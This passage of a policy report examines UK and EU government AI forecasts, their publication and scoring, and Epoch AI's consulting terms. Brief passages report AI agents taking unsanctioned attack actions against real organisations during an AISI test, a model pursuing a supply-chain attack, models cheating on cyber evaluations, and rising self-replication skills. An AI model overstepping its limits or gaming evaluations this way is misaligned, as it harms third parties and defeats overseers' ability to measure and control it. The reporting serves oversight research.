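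The department can also refuse a request on cost grounds if finding and extracting the information would take more than 24 hours of staff time, so asking for all correspondence about AI forecasting would probably fail. A better first request would be for the order form and specification, the title and date of the final report, and any decision about publishing it. These short documents would show what DSIT bought even if the report stayed secret.

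Who must answer a request also depends on the supplier. Universities are public authorities under the Act, so a requester could write directly to Cranfield as well as to DSIT. Cranfield would probably consult the department before replying, but it would have to give its own answer. RAND Europe and Rethink Priorities are private organisations and have no such duty, although the Act covers any information they hold on DSIT's behalf.

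Parliament has a stronger power. In 2022 the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee ordered the research organisation NatCen to hand over a study of disability benefits it had completed for the Department for Work and Pensions. The minister had refused to publish the study, so the committee published it. In that case it was clear that a finished report existed and that a minister had decided to withhold it.

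### Sedley's inquiry and the missing register

Freedom of information requests work best when the requester knows what to ask for. Stephen Sedley, a retired Court of Appeal judge, found in *Missing Evidence* (2016) that even departments often didn't know what research they had commissioned. The charity Sense about Science had asked him to investigate complaints that ministers were delaying awkward studies. The inquiry examined disputed cases, including research on food banks and drug policy, took evidence from people involved in government research, and asked departments what they had commissioned.

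The government was spending about £2.5 billion a year on research, but only four of 24 departments kept a database of the studies they had commissioned. Some delays looked political, but poor record-keeping was a more mundane and perhaps larger problem. Without a list of a department's studies, neither the department nor anyone else can tell whether they have been published.

Sedley recommended that the government keep a central register of all research it commissions from outside, that contracts commit departments to prompt publication, and that ministers publish the research they considered in making a policy when they announce it.

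Readers could have answered most of their questions about the three DSIT studies from a register that gave each study's supplier, its delivery date, and a link to the report or a reason for withholding it. Security is a poor argument against such a register, because DSIT has already published the titles, suppliers and prices, and a delivery date would not help an attacker. A better objection is that some officials who dislike the register would ask for a phone call or an informal briefing instead of a written report. But if the register included contracts with no written output, it would at least show how often this happened.

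The position has improved somewhat since 2016. Departments now publish "areas of research interest", which are lists of questions they would like researched. These help academics but don't record what research was bought. In 2025 the government opened a public Evaluation Registry, which lists planned, current and finished evaluations of government programmes. For evaluations, this is close to what Sedley wanted. But an evaluation looks at how well a policy has worked, so the registry would not normally include a forecast of AI developments.

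## UK reports on AI's future that were published, and whether they can be scored

Several UK government reports on the future of AI are public, so anyone can test them against events. Civil servants wrote all but the International AI Safety Report, for which DSIT agreed to pay an outside institute £720,000. Much of that report summarises existing research. The others show how officials write about the future without a contractor, though they aren't commissioned forecasts.

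### The AI 2030 scenarios and their late arrival

In 2023, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, developed five scenarios for AI in 2030. In one, a company launches what it calls AGI. In another, progress slows and investors lose interest. The full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), has January 2024 on its cover but only came out on 28 April 2025.

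Most of the substance of the fuller report was public before its cover date, which makes the 15-month delay less serious than it sounds. On 25 October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government released GO-Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). It described all five scenarios, the uncertainties behind them and the method, and GO-Science promised a fuller report "shortly". The government also mentioned the scenarios in its announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, so it was not hiding them. Both release dates are on the web page for DSIT's *Frontier AI* (2023), the discussion paper to which the scenarios were an annex.

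Readers did have to wait for the results of public workshops, charts of how widely each sector would use AI, and a list of "key turning points in 2025" for each scenario. The turning points are the easiest part to check, and they reached the public when a third of 2025 had already gone. GO-Science has not explained the gap in either edition's foreword or introduction. A general election fell in the middle of it, which may account for some of the delay. (The government's 12-week rule for social research may not cover this kind of work.)

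GO-Science built its scenarios from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. It gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. Officials removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for a final five that were diverse and interesting. The experts didn't vote on which were most likely, so if four of the five scenarios go badly, that doesn't mean there is an 80% chance of things going badly.

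### Scenarios without new UK policy

GO-Science wrote the five scenarios "policy off", meaning that the UK government introduces no new AI policies in any of them. Officials wanted to stress-test proposed laws by imagining each one in every scenario and seeing where it failed. If a scenario already included a similar law, it would be harder to tell what difference the proposed one made.

This is a sensible reason, but leaving out government action made the scenarios gloomier. Most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought a good outcome would require such action, so GO-Science also left out any scenario that was "largely benign or favourable". It put the possible benefits, such as faster drug discovery and shorter working hours, in a separate passage.

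The choice also affected the public workshops, which GO-Science commissioned from the research company Thinks. Facilitators kept reminding the 32 participants that the scenarios were negative by design, but participants still found the risks easier to picture than the opportunities. GO-Science accepts that the scenarios probably contributed to this, although participants had expressed more worry than excitement before seeing them.

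A policy-off scenario is also hard to prove wrong. Every scenario assumes that the government does nothing before 2030, which GO-Science itself calls "implausible". If a scenario describes mass unemployment caused by AI and this hasn't happened by 2030, the scenario may have been wrong, or ministers may have read it and acted. The second explanation is less plausible for events abroad, since a UK minister can't do much about a chip shortage in Taiwan.

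### What happened to the 2025 turning points

The date on the turning points has now passed. The table takes one from each scenario.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Turning point for 2025 | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open-source AI agents cause attacks and accidents | Conflict disrupts a key manufacturer's supply of advanced chips | No such disruption |
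| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Specialised AI takes jobs, and the public is furious | Data-centre shortages push developers towards narrower AI | Developers kept building more general systems |
| AI "Wild West" | Many suppliers, and a great deal of AI-assisted crime | Companies in authoritarian states sell cheap, capable AI worldwide | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did so from January |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A company launches an apparent AGI that nobody can fully test | A breakthrough in model design eases fears about the limits of scaling | Models improved quickly, mostly through new training methods and more computing power at the time of use |
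| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors have moved on | An "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis | No bust |

Some of these are easier to resolve than others. In October 2025 a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, interrupted supplies of simple chips for cars, but the scenario describes a shortage of advanced chips, so this doesn't count. The "breakthrough in model design" is harder to resolve, because people could reasonably disagree about whether a new way of training an old design qualifies.

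DeepSeek's release is the clearest match, but the public first saw the version of the forecast that gave the year 2025 three months afterwards. GO-Science's October 2023 paper describes authoritarian states releasing some of the most advanced models, without giving the year. GO-Science deserves credit for seeing the possibility early. Nothing suggests that anyone edited the turning points after January 2024, but outsiders can't confirm the date, so this can't count as a successful forecast for 2025.

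None of the turning points has a probability, so none can be given a Brier score. GO-Science said only that an AI bust could lead to a certain kind of 2030, not that one would happen. A fairer test of a set of scenarios is whether reality stays within their range. The low end of the range failed this test early. In the AI Disappoints scenario, AI systems still struggle with complex multi-step reasoning in 2030. But by February 2026 the best models could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours, according to METR's figures in GO-Science's updated edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

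### The 2026 edition

GO-Science published the update on 15 June 2026, working with AISI and DSIT. It has five rewritten scenarios, from Slow Burn, where progress slows after 2028, to Take-Off, where AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. One of them, Augmented Growth, has new themes and describes an economic boom with many new jobs. GO-Science added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The scenarios still leave out UK policy, so GO-Science evidently now thinks a scenario can turn out well without it.

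The update contains more dates than the first edition, but GO-Science put the likelihood of each scenario outside the report's scope. In the Transformation Economy scenario, for example, "AI can automate most tasks that a remote human worker could perform" from 2029. This claim includes a date and part of a test, but no probability. Someone would still have to choose the tasks and decide how well the AI must do them.

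Some sentences outside the scenarios are closer to predictions. GO-Science expects that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously", which gives a date and a rough probability but no measure of autonomy. In her foreword, the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that the scenarios are not predictions and then that AI will clearly have "a profound impact by 2030". This last claim is so broad that it would be hard to show it was wrong.

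GO-Science argues for avoiding probabilities. In 2023 it called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that can rely on too narrow a group of experts, leave out factors such as public attitudes, and underestimate or overestimate technological progress. In 2026 it added that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. Much of this is true, but scenario writers also make assumptions and leave things out. When probability forecasts are too low, people can measure by how much. And a department that can afford to prepare for only two of the five scenarios has to judge which two to choose, so if the report gives no probabilities, each department has to come up with its own.

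The new edition's scenarios could be checked, because GO-Science rates each one from 1 to 5 on six scales, including capability, adoption and labour displacement. A panel could rate the real world on the same scales in January 2031 and see which scenario came closest, though its members would still disagree about some ratings. For example, at the bottom of the capability scale, AI supports scientific discoveries but can't "autonomously drive breakthroughs". Five months after publication, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. That makes the low end look too low again, but someone could argue that the AI wasn't acting autonomously because Alpöge guided the approach.

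### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began at the Bletchley Park summit as a shared scientific assessment for governments. In April 2025 DSIT announced a £720,000 direct award to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, to hire writers, designers and proofreaders for the 2026 edition. DSIT argued in the notice, *International Resource* (2025), that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio and that only a contract with his institute could achieve this. A second DSIT notice, also titled *International Resource* (2025), confirmed the price in May and gave estimated contract dates of 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026.

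The British government has a lot of formal influence over the report. A minister appoints the chair. AISI hosts the secretariat, and nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the report work there. The Crown owns the copyright, much as DSIT owns RAND Europe's infrastructure research, but the government has licensed this report's text so that anyone can reuse it.

Bengio has most of the power over the report's content. He sets the scope, picks the writers and senior advisers, and manages the drafting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in the report that the writing team had "full discretion over its content". Reviewers included an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. This makes it harder for any one government to shelve the report or quietly change a finding, because dozens of people outside that government would know.

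The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is labelled "withdrawn" on GOV.UK because it moved to its own website, where new editions also appear. The label does not mean the report was suppressed.

According to the disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government, although the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. Such a disclaimer is normal for a document with over 100 contributors, but it means that a wrong forecast doesn't count against any particular person or government.

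### The report's forecasts

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues brought in forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. They wanted to give policymakers something more specific about the range of possible outcomes. The results vary a good deal:

| Claim | Date | Probability | Test |
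|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 55%, and later 75%, on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems | 2027 and 2030 | 50% for each | Benchmark score |
| AI completes software tasks lasting several hours, and later several days | 2027 and 2030 | None, only "if this trend continues" | METR's task length at 80% success |
| AI uses 7.4% of US electricity | End of 2030 | Median estimate | Needs an agreed way of counting AI's share |
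| Six years of AI progress happen in two | "The next few years" | 20% from AI forecasting experts, 8% from superforecasters | None stated |
| Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates (four OECD scenarios) | 2030 | None | Descriptions only |

The mathematics forecast is the easiest to score, and it already looks too cautious. In September 2026, Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it. But a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens, so a reader would need the forecasters' full range to judge them. They were badly wrong if they gave such a high score by 2026 only a 5% chance, but not if they gave it 30%.

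The software forecast has a good measure but inconsistent dates. Bengio and colleagues give 2027 for tasks lasting several hours on one page and 2027–2028 on the next. The forecasts for computing power are also inconsistent. The summary of the chapter on future capabilities gives 125-fold growth by 2030 in the computing power used to train the largest models, while a later passage gives about 3,000-fold growth if the recent trend continues. At the report's growth rate of five times a year, three years of growth gives 125 and five years gives 3,125, so the two figures probably start from different years. They differ by a factor of about 25, and anyone resolving the forecast in 2030 would have to guess which one to use.

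The report's evidence also dated quickly. It stopped in December 2025, when the best AI systems could complete software tasks of just over two hours 50% of the time. By February 2026, when the report came out, that had risen to 12 hours, according to GO-Science. GO-Science puts the figure for March 2024 at about four minutes, so it doubled about 7.5 times in between, or once every three months. The report gives a doubling time of seven months, but for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. The OECD scenario in which progress stalls after 2025 was also out of date almost as soon as it was published.

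### AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI depends less on other people's measurements because it tests AI models itself. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, draws on two years of those tests. It covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to act without supervision, and how well companies' safeguards hold up. It also covers social effects, such as people using chatbots for emotional support. In tests of some of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

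These are measurements of what models could already do, and they include no dated probabilities about what models will do next. The closest thing to a projection is AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling about every eight months. A reader who extends that trend would expect models to go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in two years.

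Anyone who did so would soon have underestimated progress. In May 2026 AISI reported that the doubling had become faster over time and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. With a doubling every four months, the one-hour task would become a 64-hour task in two years instead of an eight-hour one. AISI found this by continuing to run similar tests, and it published the comparison, which few of the other bodies described here have done with their own claims.

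AISI's later work also shows why a trend like this is difficult to turn into a scorable forecast. AISI found in 2026 that letting models use more computing power during a test changes how capable they appear and how fast frontier capabilities seem to be improving. In July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A forecast that AI will complete a 40-hour cyber task by 2028 would have to specify how much computing power the model may use and what counts as cheating, because otherwise two honest testers could get different answers.

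### Official probability words and the cyber threat

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, does put probabilities on its claims, but in words. UK intelligence analysts use a standard scale set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for standards in their work:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
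| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps between the ranges keep neighbouring terms distinct. The scale makes rough scoring possible because a reader can replace "unlikely" with 30%.

In January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. Its main judgement was that AI "will almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" over the next two years. That period ended in January 2026. The NCSC's figures give the judgement some support, since it handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The total number of incidents it handled was almost unchanged, falling from 430 to 429, but the NCSC sees only a small share of all attacks, so this total is weak evidence about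 their overall volume.

Neither figure shows what AI contributed. The claim is causal, so checking it would require knowing how many attacks there would have been without AI. Most people would probably still accept that it came true. A 95% forecast would then have a Brier score of 0.0025, which is almost perfect but not very impressive, since few people in 2024 expected AI to make cyberattacks rarer or milder.

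The same assessment makes a riskier claim, that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were unlikely before 2025. No publicly known attack from 2024 clearly contradicts it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign, but that campaign came well after the deadline. If "unlikely" is read as 30% and the forecast held, the NCSC's Brier score would be 0.09. But the NCSC never defined "more advanced uses", and a victim may not know that an attacker used AI. GCHQ's analysts are best placed to resolve the forecast, but they would be using information they can't publish.

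In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would still have to be involved. As of early December 2026, that deadline is less than a month away. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack made through software or services the target relies on.

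This incident arguably makes the NCSC wrong, since no human had told the model to attack anybody. But the NCSC was probably thinking of criminals and hostile states, and pursuing an attack is not the same as completing an advanced one from start to finish. If the incident counts, a 30% forecast scores 0.49. If it doesn't, and nothing else happens by the end of the month, the forecast scores 0.09. The NCSC could have avoided this ambiguity by adding two sentences to define "fully automated" and "advanced".

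GO-Science used similar language in October 2023, writing that a few more companies were "likely to enter the market in the next 18 months" with frontier models, and suggested Amazon and Apple as candidates. By the deadline of April 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had released its first model (November 2023) and Amazon had announced its Nova models (December 2024), but Apple had produced nothing close to the frontier. If xAI and Amazon are enough to count as "a few", and if "likely" has its official meaning, a forecast of 65% scores 0.12. This is about the closest the published UK work comes to a scorable forecast by officials, who also warned in the same paper against relying on forecasts.

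### Whether AISI's new remit changed the subjects

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT announced that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also have a new team, run with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI.

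AISI's blog gives a rough picture of what changed. Crime became a regular subject, including fraud and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities were already central in May 2024. Since the change, AISI has also continued to publish plenty of research that has little to do with security, such as whether chatbots misinform voters, whether they flatter their users, and how much they improve office workers' productivity. None of the posts listed from before the change is mainly about bias, so the blog isn't evidence that AISI dropped the subject.

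Bias did lose ground in two reports to which AISI contributed. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, published a month before the change of name, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left those subjects to other efforts, including a new United Nations panel. GO-Science's first edition listed action on bias among its "low regret" policies, and biased decisions were part of its definition of unsafe AI. In the 2026 edition, GO-Science renamed the "Safety" scale "Security", and the definition no longer mentions bias. (The change was not quite thorough, as one sentence still refers to a score of "5 on Safety".)

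The timing fits the idea that AISI's new remit influenced both reports, but there are other explanations. Bengio had the final say on the international report's scope and attributes the change to extensive consultation. GO-Science says its new labels came from peer reviewers' requests for clearer names. Early outlines or the secretariat's correspondence might settle the question, but neither is public. Bengio and colleagues also still cover the subject, reporting that AI models answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture correctly but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. They present this as a limitation of current systems, in a different chapter from the risks.

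## Epoch AI's government clients and what it discloses about them

If a department publishes little about a study it has paid for, the supplier may publish more. Epoch AI, which may have done the work under DSIT's 2024 forecasting contract with Rethink Priorities, keeps a public list of its clients. Epoch AI's *Funders* page names 13 of them, mostly AI companies, investors and research organisations. Three are public bodies:

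| Client | Year | Epoch's description of the work | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | 2024/25 | Consultations | None named |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK funder of high-risk research | 2025 | Data insight on GPU generations | Yes |
| EU AI Office | 2026 | Technical consultations | None named |

This list gives each client, the approximate date, and the type of work Epoch did. For DSIT and the AI Office, Epoch doesn't say what the question was, what it found, or whether any of the work later became public. It gives no prices for any client.

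It is therefore unclear whether Epoch forecast anything for either of them. A "technical consultation" could be a commissioned forecast, such as an estimate of when AI models will reach some dangerous capability, or it could be an hour spent explaining how to measure the computing power used to train a model.

Epoch discloses far more about its donors than about its government clients, often listing exact amounts. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, whose listed gifts since 2022 total about $47.8 million. DSIT paid £66,201 for the 2024 forecasting contract. If Epoch's government work is on that scale, it could afford to lose a government client over a disagreement, which gives its independence some protection.

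### The GPU study for ARIA

The ARIA study is the only listed government work with a matching publication. Epoch AI estimated the total computing power of AI chips from NVIDIA, the main designer of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI computing. The estimate covered each quarter up to the end of 2024 and was divided by chip generation. By then, the total had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019, and the Hopper generation accounted for 77% of it.

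Epoch published the quarterly figures, so anyone can check the arithmetic. The total rose about 72-fold between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, or by a factor of 2.35 a year.

Epoch also found that a generation tends to fall below half of the total about four years after its introduction. In the published figures, Volta took a little over four years and its successor, Ampere, a little under. Applying this pattern to Hopper, which first appears in early 2023, gives a date of about early 2027, although two generations are weak evidence for a rule. The result is nearly a scorable forecast but lacks a probability.

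The growth rate of 2.3 times a year has held up fairly well so far. Epoch AI reported on its *Data Insights* page in November 2026 that total AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the newer one isn't limited to NVIDIA. Still, someone at ARIA who had planned on 2.3 would not have been far off.

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, describes work on computing trends for ARIA, which is probably the same job. Epoch gave ARIA a brief private report on its "strategic questions" and publicly released the data it had collected. Outsiders can therefore check the trend but can't see the conclusions Epoch gave ARIA. A freedom of information request to ARIA wouldn't help, because Parliament left the agency out of the Freedom of Information Act.

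### Epoch's policy on publication

When Epoch decides whether to take on a client, it considers whether it can publish the work and whether it will have full editorial independence over "publishable outputs". It gives priority to projects with public results but allows exceptions, such as advice to governments on sensitive topics, where it tries to find "acceptable compromises". Sevilla adds that Epoch can't disclose the details of upcoming regulation.

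The promise of editorial independence is weaker than it appears because it covers only what Epoch can publish. A client that disliked a finding could suppress it without asking for a change in wording if it got the whole topic treated as sensitive. Nothing suggests that any government has done this to Epoch, but the policy has no test for what counts as sensitive.

Epoch's promise to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements has a similar gap, since it refers only to agreements "with industry". Epoch does list government clients, but it hasn't explicitly committed to doing so.

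The promise about industry matters because Epoch has previously failed to fully disclose industry funding. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch initially disclosed this only to contributing mathematicians who asked. Epoch later called this a mistake and promised not to release another benchmark without naming the funder.

### Gaps in the client list

Epoch "may omit" engagements worth less than $30,000 from the list "for simplicity". It doesn't say whether it adds together several small jobs for one client, so a ministry that bought three $20,000 briefings in a year might or might not appear.

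Government records can fill part of this gap. UK central departments generally have to publish a notice for contracts worth £12,000 or more. Epoch's $30,000 threshold is well over £20,000, so a small job could have a public notice without appearing on Epoch's list. A search for Epoch's name may miss contracts from before early 2025, when it became an independent charity, because they might have been in the name of its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities.

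Epoch AI's impact report for 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026) provides another way to check the client list. Epoch counted 13 commissioned projects and consultations that year, and the report's text names 13, if each is counted once. The match may be a coincidence rather than a sign that Epoch left nothing out, because the client list also includes a 2025 job for Blitzy, a software company, that the report doesn't mention.

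Epoch describes some kind of product for nine of the 13, such as a benchmark, a model evaluation or a report. The other four are simply "consultations", two of them for investment firms and two for governments (AISI and the EU AI Office). The largest forecast among the nine is *AI in 2030*, in which Epoch extended trends in computing power, electricity and data to 2030 and estimated what they would mean for software, mathematics, biology and weather prediction. Google DeepMind commissioned it, and Epoch published it. So paying for a forecast of AI progress and letting the public read it is perfectly possible, even for a client with plenty of commercial secrets. (A company that wants a public report will choose a question it is happy to see in public, of course, and a regulator can't always do that.)

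The impact report and the client list also give different dates for Epoch's consulting for the EU AI Office. The report gives 2025, and the list gives only 2026. There may have been two jobs, or one that ran from 2025 into 2026. The list has a single line for DSIT, although Sevilla wrote that Epoch had worked with the department "repeatedly". That line may include the AISI consultation, since AISI is part of DSIT. Nothing in the line refers to the interviews with AI researchers that Epoch published in 2024 with AISI funding.

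The list doesn't include unpaid advice. In 2025 Epoch staff gave unpaid briefings to members of the US Congress, congressional staff and the UK government's AI directorate. Those briefings could have influenced policy as much as any paid consultation, but the only public record of them is a sentence in the impact report.

### The retainer and its terms

Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* page advertises a retainer called "Epoch on demand". Clients get answers to queries within 24 hours, and the service includes analysis of new AI models and "AI market forecasts". Right after describing the retainer, Epoch names the EU AI Office among its "current and former clients", but it may mean its clients in general, not just those on the retainer. An earlier sales page offered monthly briefs and private one-hour calls within four business days. A client might use a call to check a company's claim about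 how much computing power it used to train a model.

Under Epoch AI's *Consultation General Terms and Conditions*, Epoch owns everything it produces and the client may only use it internally. The client needs written consent each time it wants to reproduce any of the material or even refer to Epoch publicly. Ownership works almost the opposite way in DSIT's contract with RAND Europe. DSIT could quote one figure from an unpublished RAND report, but under Epoch's terms it would need Epoch's consent to do the same with Epoch's work.

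Each side must also keep the other's non-public information confidential. Epoch could apparently publish a forecast it had sold to a ministry, as long as it left out anything the ministry had told it in confidence. A ministry that objected might not hire Epoch again.

Epoch's staff may reuse general ideas they remember from a consultation if they don't identify the client. Suppose an official asks in March how quickly the cost of running AI models is falling. Epoch could publish an article on the subject in June. The public would benefit, but outsiders couldn't trace the article to the official's question.

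Epoch AI has no duty to update its advice, which matters a lot in a field that changes so quickly. By Epoch AI's count, the share of mathematics preprints (papers not yet formally published) that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. An official still using the April figure in September would have been badly out of date.

The terms also state that clients "may not, and have no right to, rely on" the advice, which is odd given that Epoch's stated mission is to inform important decisions. Its lawyers presumably wanted to prevent lawsuits. Epoch AI's *General Disclaimer of Consulting Services* is milder, stating only that the work is not meant to be the "sole basis" for a decision.

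It isn't public whether any government accepted these terms. They apply to people who book through Epoch's website and require disputes to go to the courts of Alameda County, California. A British ministry or the European Commission would be unlikely to accept those courts, so both probably used their own contracts. Under DSIT's usual terms, the department would own the work.

Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, and one clause bars clients from giving it inside information that could move a share price. The clause fits government clients particularly badly because it mostly concerns information about the client itself, which makes sense only if the client is a listed company. A regulator has no shares, but its plans for AI rules could move the share prices of the companies it regulates. Those plans might be covered by a catch-all phrase about anything the law treats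 as inside information. There is no evidence that Epoch has ever traded on what an official told it, and outsiders can ask whether it has only because Epoch discloses its investments.

### The Forecasting Research Institute and GovAI

The Forecasting Research Institute also advises people in government. In its profile on the discussion site EA Forum (*Forecasting Research Institute*), it says it works with policymakers and nonprofit organisations to design forecasting tools, but it does not name them there.

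The Forecasting Research Institute's donors are easier to trace. Open Philanthropy's grant page *Forecasting Research Institute* lists $10,080,000 for the institute's general costs. Open Philanthropy gave another $1,071,000 over two years to set up a panel of AI experts, evidently the one that became LEAP. A philanthropic funder, rather than a government, therefore paid for at least a large part of the work on LEAP's forecasts.

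US charities also have to file public tax returns. The data website Intellispect has a copy of one of the institute's returns, apparently for 2023, which lists $0 in government grants. But fees for services go on a different line, so the institute could have sold advice to a ministry and still reported no grants, and the line for fees wouldn't name the ministry.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute rather than a forecasting group, has a similar relationship with officials. Its annual report for 2025 mentions "a growing number of requests for expert input" from AI companies and from government bodies writing policy, but identifies them only by type. Epoch's one-line entries are more informative because they include a name and a year. They are also more useful than a tax return to someone who wants to know which government to send an information request to.

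### Private advice and the missing record

A government has good reason to buy private advice when it needs an answer quickly. When DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, officials needed to know within days whether US limits on chip exports had failed. An analyst who already tracks chips and training costs can answer that on the phone. A publishable report would take weeks, and ministers would have to respond publicly before it was ready.

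Private advice can also be franker. An analyst might tell an official, "I'd guess 30%, but I haven't looked at the data properly", and leave that guess out of a published report. Epoch also learns from officials' questions which subjects are urgent.

Secrecy is easiest to defend when publishing the question would reveal a plan. If a regulator asks how many companies a new threshold for computing power would affect, publishing that question would show companies which threshold it is considering. But the analysis behind the answer need not be secret. Epoch AI has published projections, under three scenarios, of how many AI models will exceed various computing thresholds in the coming years, and suggests that regulators use them to judge whether such thresholds are practical. A regulator could look up its threshold in a table of such projections without revealing which one it was considering.

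The government loses the chance to learn whom to trust, because when the official who took the call moves to another job, the successor finds only an invoice and perhaps a page of notes. Epoch's public work is a partial substitute, since anyone can check its record on chip trends. That record is less informative about answers given in 24 hours, which may have had less review and may concern politics or regulation rather than chips.

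According to Sevilla, DSIT came back to Epoch, so its officials presumably found the advice useful. To know whether it was also accurate, they would have needed to write it down and review it a year or two later.

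## The EU AI Office: published studies, private tools and pooled company forecasts

The EU AI Office, another of Epoch's government clients, is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing.

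To enforce these rules, the AI Office needs some idea of how many models will cross the threshold and how soon models will become more dangerous. The Commission has published outside studies relevant to the first question. For the second, it has looked for contractors to build tests that will stay private and discussed pooling forecasts from the companies it regulates.

### Six studies by outside experts

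On 14 October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released six studies by outside experts on how to apply the Act to general-purpose models. Their topics include how to measure training compute (the computing power used to train a model), when a modified model counts as a new one, and whether a model's number of users should affect its classification. The training compute study's licence lets anyone republish it with credit, and is far more open than DSIT's terms for RAND Europe's infrastructure research.

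The studies came out late. The experts' work informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on which companies and models the rules cover, but companies had to prepare for the rules, which took effect on 2 August, without seeing the research. If the Commission had followed the advice Stephen Sedley gave British ministers, it would have published the research with the guidelines.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) contains the projection that is easiest to check. One of its four authors is Epoch's Jaime Sevilla, though it is unclear whether this work is among the consultations Epoch lists for the AI Office. The Commission states that the study's contents don't necessarily reflect its position. The editors, who work for the Joint Research Centre, say the contents are the authors' opinion and not their own. The authors warn that being listed as an author doesn't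 imply agreement with every claim. As with the International AI Safety Report, nobody has clearly endorsed any particular number.

The editors also mention an internal report, "General Purpose AI Models under the AI Act", which the centre and two outside experts wrote in 2024. It covered compute, capabilities and systemic risks. The only conclusion the editors give is that further research was necessary.

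Another published study, by Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), could help with writing forecasts. It proposes a way to decide whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", the legal term for capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. The regulator picks a varied set of benchmarks and uses a statistical method, principal components analysis, to find the common pattern in models' scores and weight each benchmark. It then compares a model's combined score with a threshold based on a reference model. Someone could forecast when a given company will pass that threshold, and the test would show whether the forecast was right.

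But Hobbhahn and colleagues also advise updating the approach every six months, because AI develops quickly. By 2027, there might be no valid way to test a forecast written for the 2025 version unless the regulator had kept running that version alongside the new one.

### A projection of 25 to 2,007 models

Erben and colleagues projected the total number of models that would have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their projections range from 25 models, presumably for August 2025, to 2,007, presumably for August 2026. The caption calls the ranges confidence intervals but doesn't give the confidence level, so a reader can't tell whether to expect a result outside them one time in five or one time in 20.

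A range this wide is of little use for planning. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. That would be four people per model if the unit had 25 models to supervise, but only one person for about every 20 models if it had 2,007.

Only the August 2025 projection can easily be checked against a public count. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were over the threshold, and another 22 that it thought were under but couldn't rule out. The true number was therefore probably between 33 and 55, above the bottom of the projected range. This is weak support for the projection, because Epoch's count is hardly independent of it. Erben and colleagues built the projection on Epoch's data, and their study came out two months after August 2025.

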